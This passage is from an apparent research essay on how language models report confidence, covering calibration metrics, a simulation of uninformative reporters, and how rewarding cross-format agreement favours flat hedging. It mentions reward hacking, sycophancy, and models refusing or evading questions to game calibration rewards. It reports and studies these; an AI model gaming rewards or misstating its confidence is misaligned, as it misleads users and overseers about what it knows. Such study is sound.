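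This is strong evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence. The researchers defined a confident question as one where the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than the abstention option, so the difference they added may partly represent a preference for answering over abstaining. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of the abstention option, which is nearly the same as the outcome.

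A model's decision to abstain also reflects more than its doubt. In another experiment, GPT-4o was told to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold. When its token confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. A speaker who was 80% confident and followed the instruction would always answer at that threshold. GPT-4o's abstentions thus reflected both doubt and considerable extra caution, so a hedge can be partly sincere and partly a product of its format.

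### The usual error is overconfidence

On factual questions, models sound too sure far more often than they hedge too much. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, tested a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters that got 13.79% of mathematics problems right. Its calibration error was 0.77, which means its average stated confidence was about 91% if its confidence was too high throughout. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers left models severely overconfident.

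*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters teach models to sound confident, because when they compare pairs of answers during training, they often prefer a fluent, confident answer to one that admits doubt. The argument is philosophical and relies on earlier findings. *Demands Are All You Need* suggests the opposite, that raters prefer cautious answers and so teach models to hedge.

Both could be right, each about different questions. Without added instructions, the three models in the LessWrong study scored 1.59 for hedging on matters of opinion but 0.07 on easy facts. Raters may prefer a balanced answer on whether social media needs regulation and a direct one on who wrote Hamlet. Neither work tests this by training a model on such ratings.

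For factual questions, then, a 30% prior that a hedge is an artifact is probably too high. When a model writes "probably" but states 97% confidence, readers should usually doubt the number before the hedge.

### Agreement without information

If a mismatch proves little, agreement might seem to prove more. A simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* shows how an uninformative reporter can pass some of the usual tests. It generated 100,000 questions of random difficulty with ten answers each, so that about half of all answers were right. It then scored four artificial reporters:

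| Reporter | ECE | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which answers are right | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knows only how hard each question is | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Says 0% or 100% at random, according to difficulty | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Always says 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Stability is high when answers with the same meaning get the same confidence, and sensitivity is high when answers with different meanings get different confidence. If half the answers are right, a model that always gives 50% confidence is perfectly stable and perfectly calibrated, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. If only 28% were right, its calibration error would be 0.22.

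The simulation doesn't compare formats, but the same reporter would give consistent answers in most of them. It would always write 50%, choose the label "even chance" and give "True" a probability of 0.50, so the mean gap between these formats would be zero. The Spearman correlation between them would be undefined because the reports never vary.

The reporter that uses only the question's difficulty is harder to detect. It ignores the answer, giving 1869 and 1859 the same confidence for the Suez question, yet it has an AUROC of 0.83. If a model's confidence works this way, as Moran and Whiting's results suggest it partly does, it could agree well across formats and even predict errors without the model having judged any particular answer.

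### What happens when training rewards agreement

Developers could try to train models to agree across formats, but a reward for agreement alone also rewards uninformative reports. Suppose a model reports

$$r_f = m + k\,(c + \varepsilon_f - m),$$

where $m$ is its average credence and $k$ controls how far its reports spread out. At $k=1$ the model reports its credence $c$ plus some noise, and at $k=0$ it reports $m$ for every question. If the noise in each format is independent with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the expected squared gap between two formats is

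$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_A-r_B)^2\big] = 2k^2\sigma_\varepsilon^2.$$

Training could reduce the gap by making the noise smaller, as intended. But it can also eliminate the gap by setting $k$ to zero, and the reward does not distinguish between the two.

Rewarding agreement across formats doesn't determine which constant a model gives, since 95% for everything agrees as well as 50% for everything. Adding a check that confidence in a claim and in its negation sum to 1 does determine it, because a model that gives the same number $m$ to both satisfies $m + m = 1$ only when $m$ is 0.50. A penalty for confident mistakes would also push an overconfident model toward 0.50, so rewards that look sensible separately can together favour uniform hedging.

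Rewarding accuracy as well limits the damage. If training minimises the squared error of both reports plus $\lambda$ times the squared gap between them, and credences are calibrated with variance $\sigma_c^2$, the best spread is

$$k = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + (1+\lambda)\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.20 for credences and 0.10 for noise, $k$ is 0.80 when agreement is not rewarded ($\lambda = 0$), which only corrects for noise. It falls to 0.67 when $\lambda$ is 1 and to 0.27 when $\lambda$ is 10. A heavy weight on agreement therefore makes reports much flatter than the model's credences, even when accuracy is also rewarded.

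In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) trained three models to match their stated confidence to their token probabilities. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers copied each response, replaced the percentage with the token probability of the chosen option, and trained the model to prefer the edited copy to the original, whether or not the answer was correct. The table shows averages over four question sets.

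| Model | Spearman correlation, before | Spearman correlation, after | Mean gap, before | Mean gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.34 | 0.42 | 9.9 points | 5.0 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 | 0.13 | 23.0 points | 48.9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 | 0.23 | 38.7 points | 44.0 points |

Training improved agreement only in Gemma. Most of Gemma's reports in both formats were already between 90% and 100%, and the researchers say that part of the improvement may come from a collapse towards high values. The gap grew in the other two models and more than doubled in Mistral, possibly because this kind of training makes one exact number more likely than another but doesn't directly reward numbers for being close to the target.

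*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* trains a model to choose hedging words that match the consistency of its repeated answers. It aims to change the hedges without changing the claims. The hedges can't all become the same phrase if the training examples vary in consistency, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would learn to state it without a hedge. Both methods match only one pair of confidence measures, and neither was tested to see whether the improvement carries over to rankings or yes/no judgments.

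Training on other kinds of agreement has produced similar failures. *From the Inside Out* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems with the model's own most common answer counted as correct. Its sampled answers became more uniform much faster than in training with the real answers, but accuracy didn't rise to match. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a score for finding the first mistake in each worked solution without an answer key also favoured always marking the first step wrong or never marking any step wrong. The researchers had to add a correction that applies when more than 75% of a batch falls into these two patterns.

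Consistency training can also strengthen unwanted behavior that is already consistent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that the same training methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its tests, but increased sycophancy, its tendency to agree with the user. The likely reason is that hacks depend on the details of each test, while agreeing with the user works almost everywhere. The study didn't look at hedging, but by the same reasoning, consistency training would remove a hedge that appears in only one format and preserve one that appears in all of them.

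Rewards based on the truth have a milder version of this problem. In three standard methods that Wang and colleagues examined, calibration rewards made the models' confidence scores more accurate on average but less useful for finding mistakes. Calibration error fell from about 25% to 7.8–14.2%, while AUROC fell from 70.8–73.5% to 64.1–68.0%.

A model can lower its calibration error by giving worse answers. Li and colleagues, who trained models to state their confidence before answering, warn that adding a separate reward for calibrated confidence can teach a model to refuse or evade questions. A refusal counts as wrong, so a stated confidence near zero is almost perfectly calibrated. Their method applies the confidence reward only to the part of the reply that states the confidence and the answer reward only to the part that contains the answer, which removes the incentive to give worse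 answers.

### Which hedges would still pass

If a model says 50% for every canal, forcing it to rank them can show that it knows more than its stated confidence suggests. If its rankings are no better than chance, the two formats agree, but that agreement would not help find errors, and the model might just know nothing about canals.

A hedge that shrinks every report towards 50% is harder to detect. Suppose a model turns each credence $c$ into

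$$r = 0.5 + 0.3\,(c - 0.5).$$

If training shrinks a model's ratings towards 0.5, credences of 0.97, 0.80 and 0.30 might become ratings of 0.64, 0.59 and 0.44. The order hasn't changed, so the ratings have the same AUROC as the credences. The ratings for a claim and its negation still sum to 1, because both move towards 0.5 by the same amount. If training also shrank labels and P(True) in the same way, all the formats would agree.

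Hedging that shrinks reported confidence toward 0.50 can be detected without an answer key by checking combined claims. Suppose the model's credence is 0.80 that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and 0.50 that the Kiel Canal opened in 1895, and that it treats the two claims as independent. Its credence that both are true should then be 0.40. If hedging moves each report 70% of the way toward 0.50, the model reports 0.59, 0.50 and 0.47. The third report is inconsistent with the first two, whose product is 0.295.

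A more systematic hedge would pass this check as well. There are four possible combinations of the two claims being true or false. Suppose the model gives its own beliefs a weight of 30% and treats the four combinations as equally likely for the remaining 70%. It again reports 0.59 for Suez and 0.50 for Kiel, but its report for both claims together is

$$0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.7 \times 0.25 = 0.295,$$

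which is exactly what the rules of probability require. These are the coherent reports of a speaker who knows much less than the model does. If training taught the model to answer this way in every format, comparing formats would reveal nothing wrong. Questions with known answers could still expose the hedge, because if the model's own credences are calibrated, about 80% of the claims it reports at 59% would turn out to be true.
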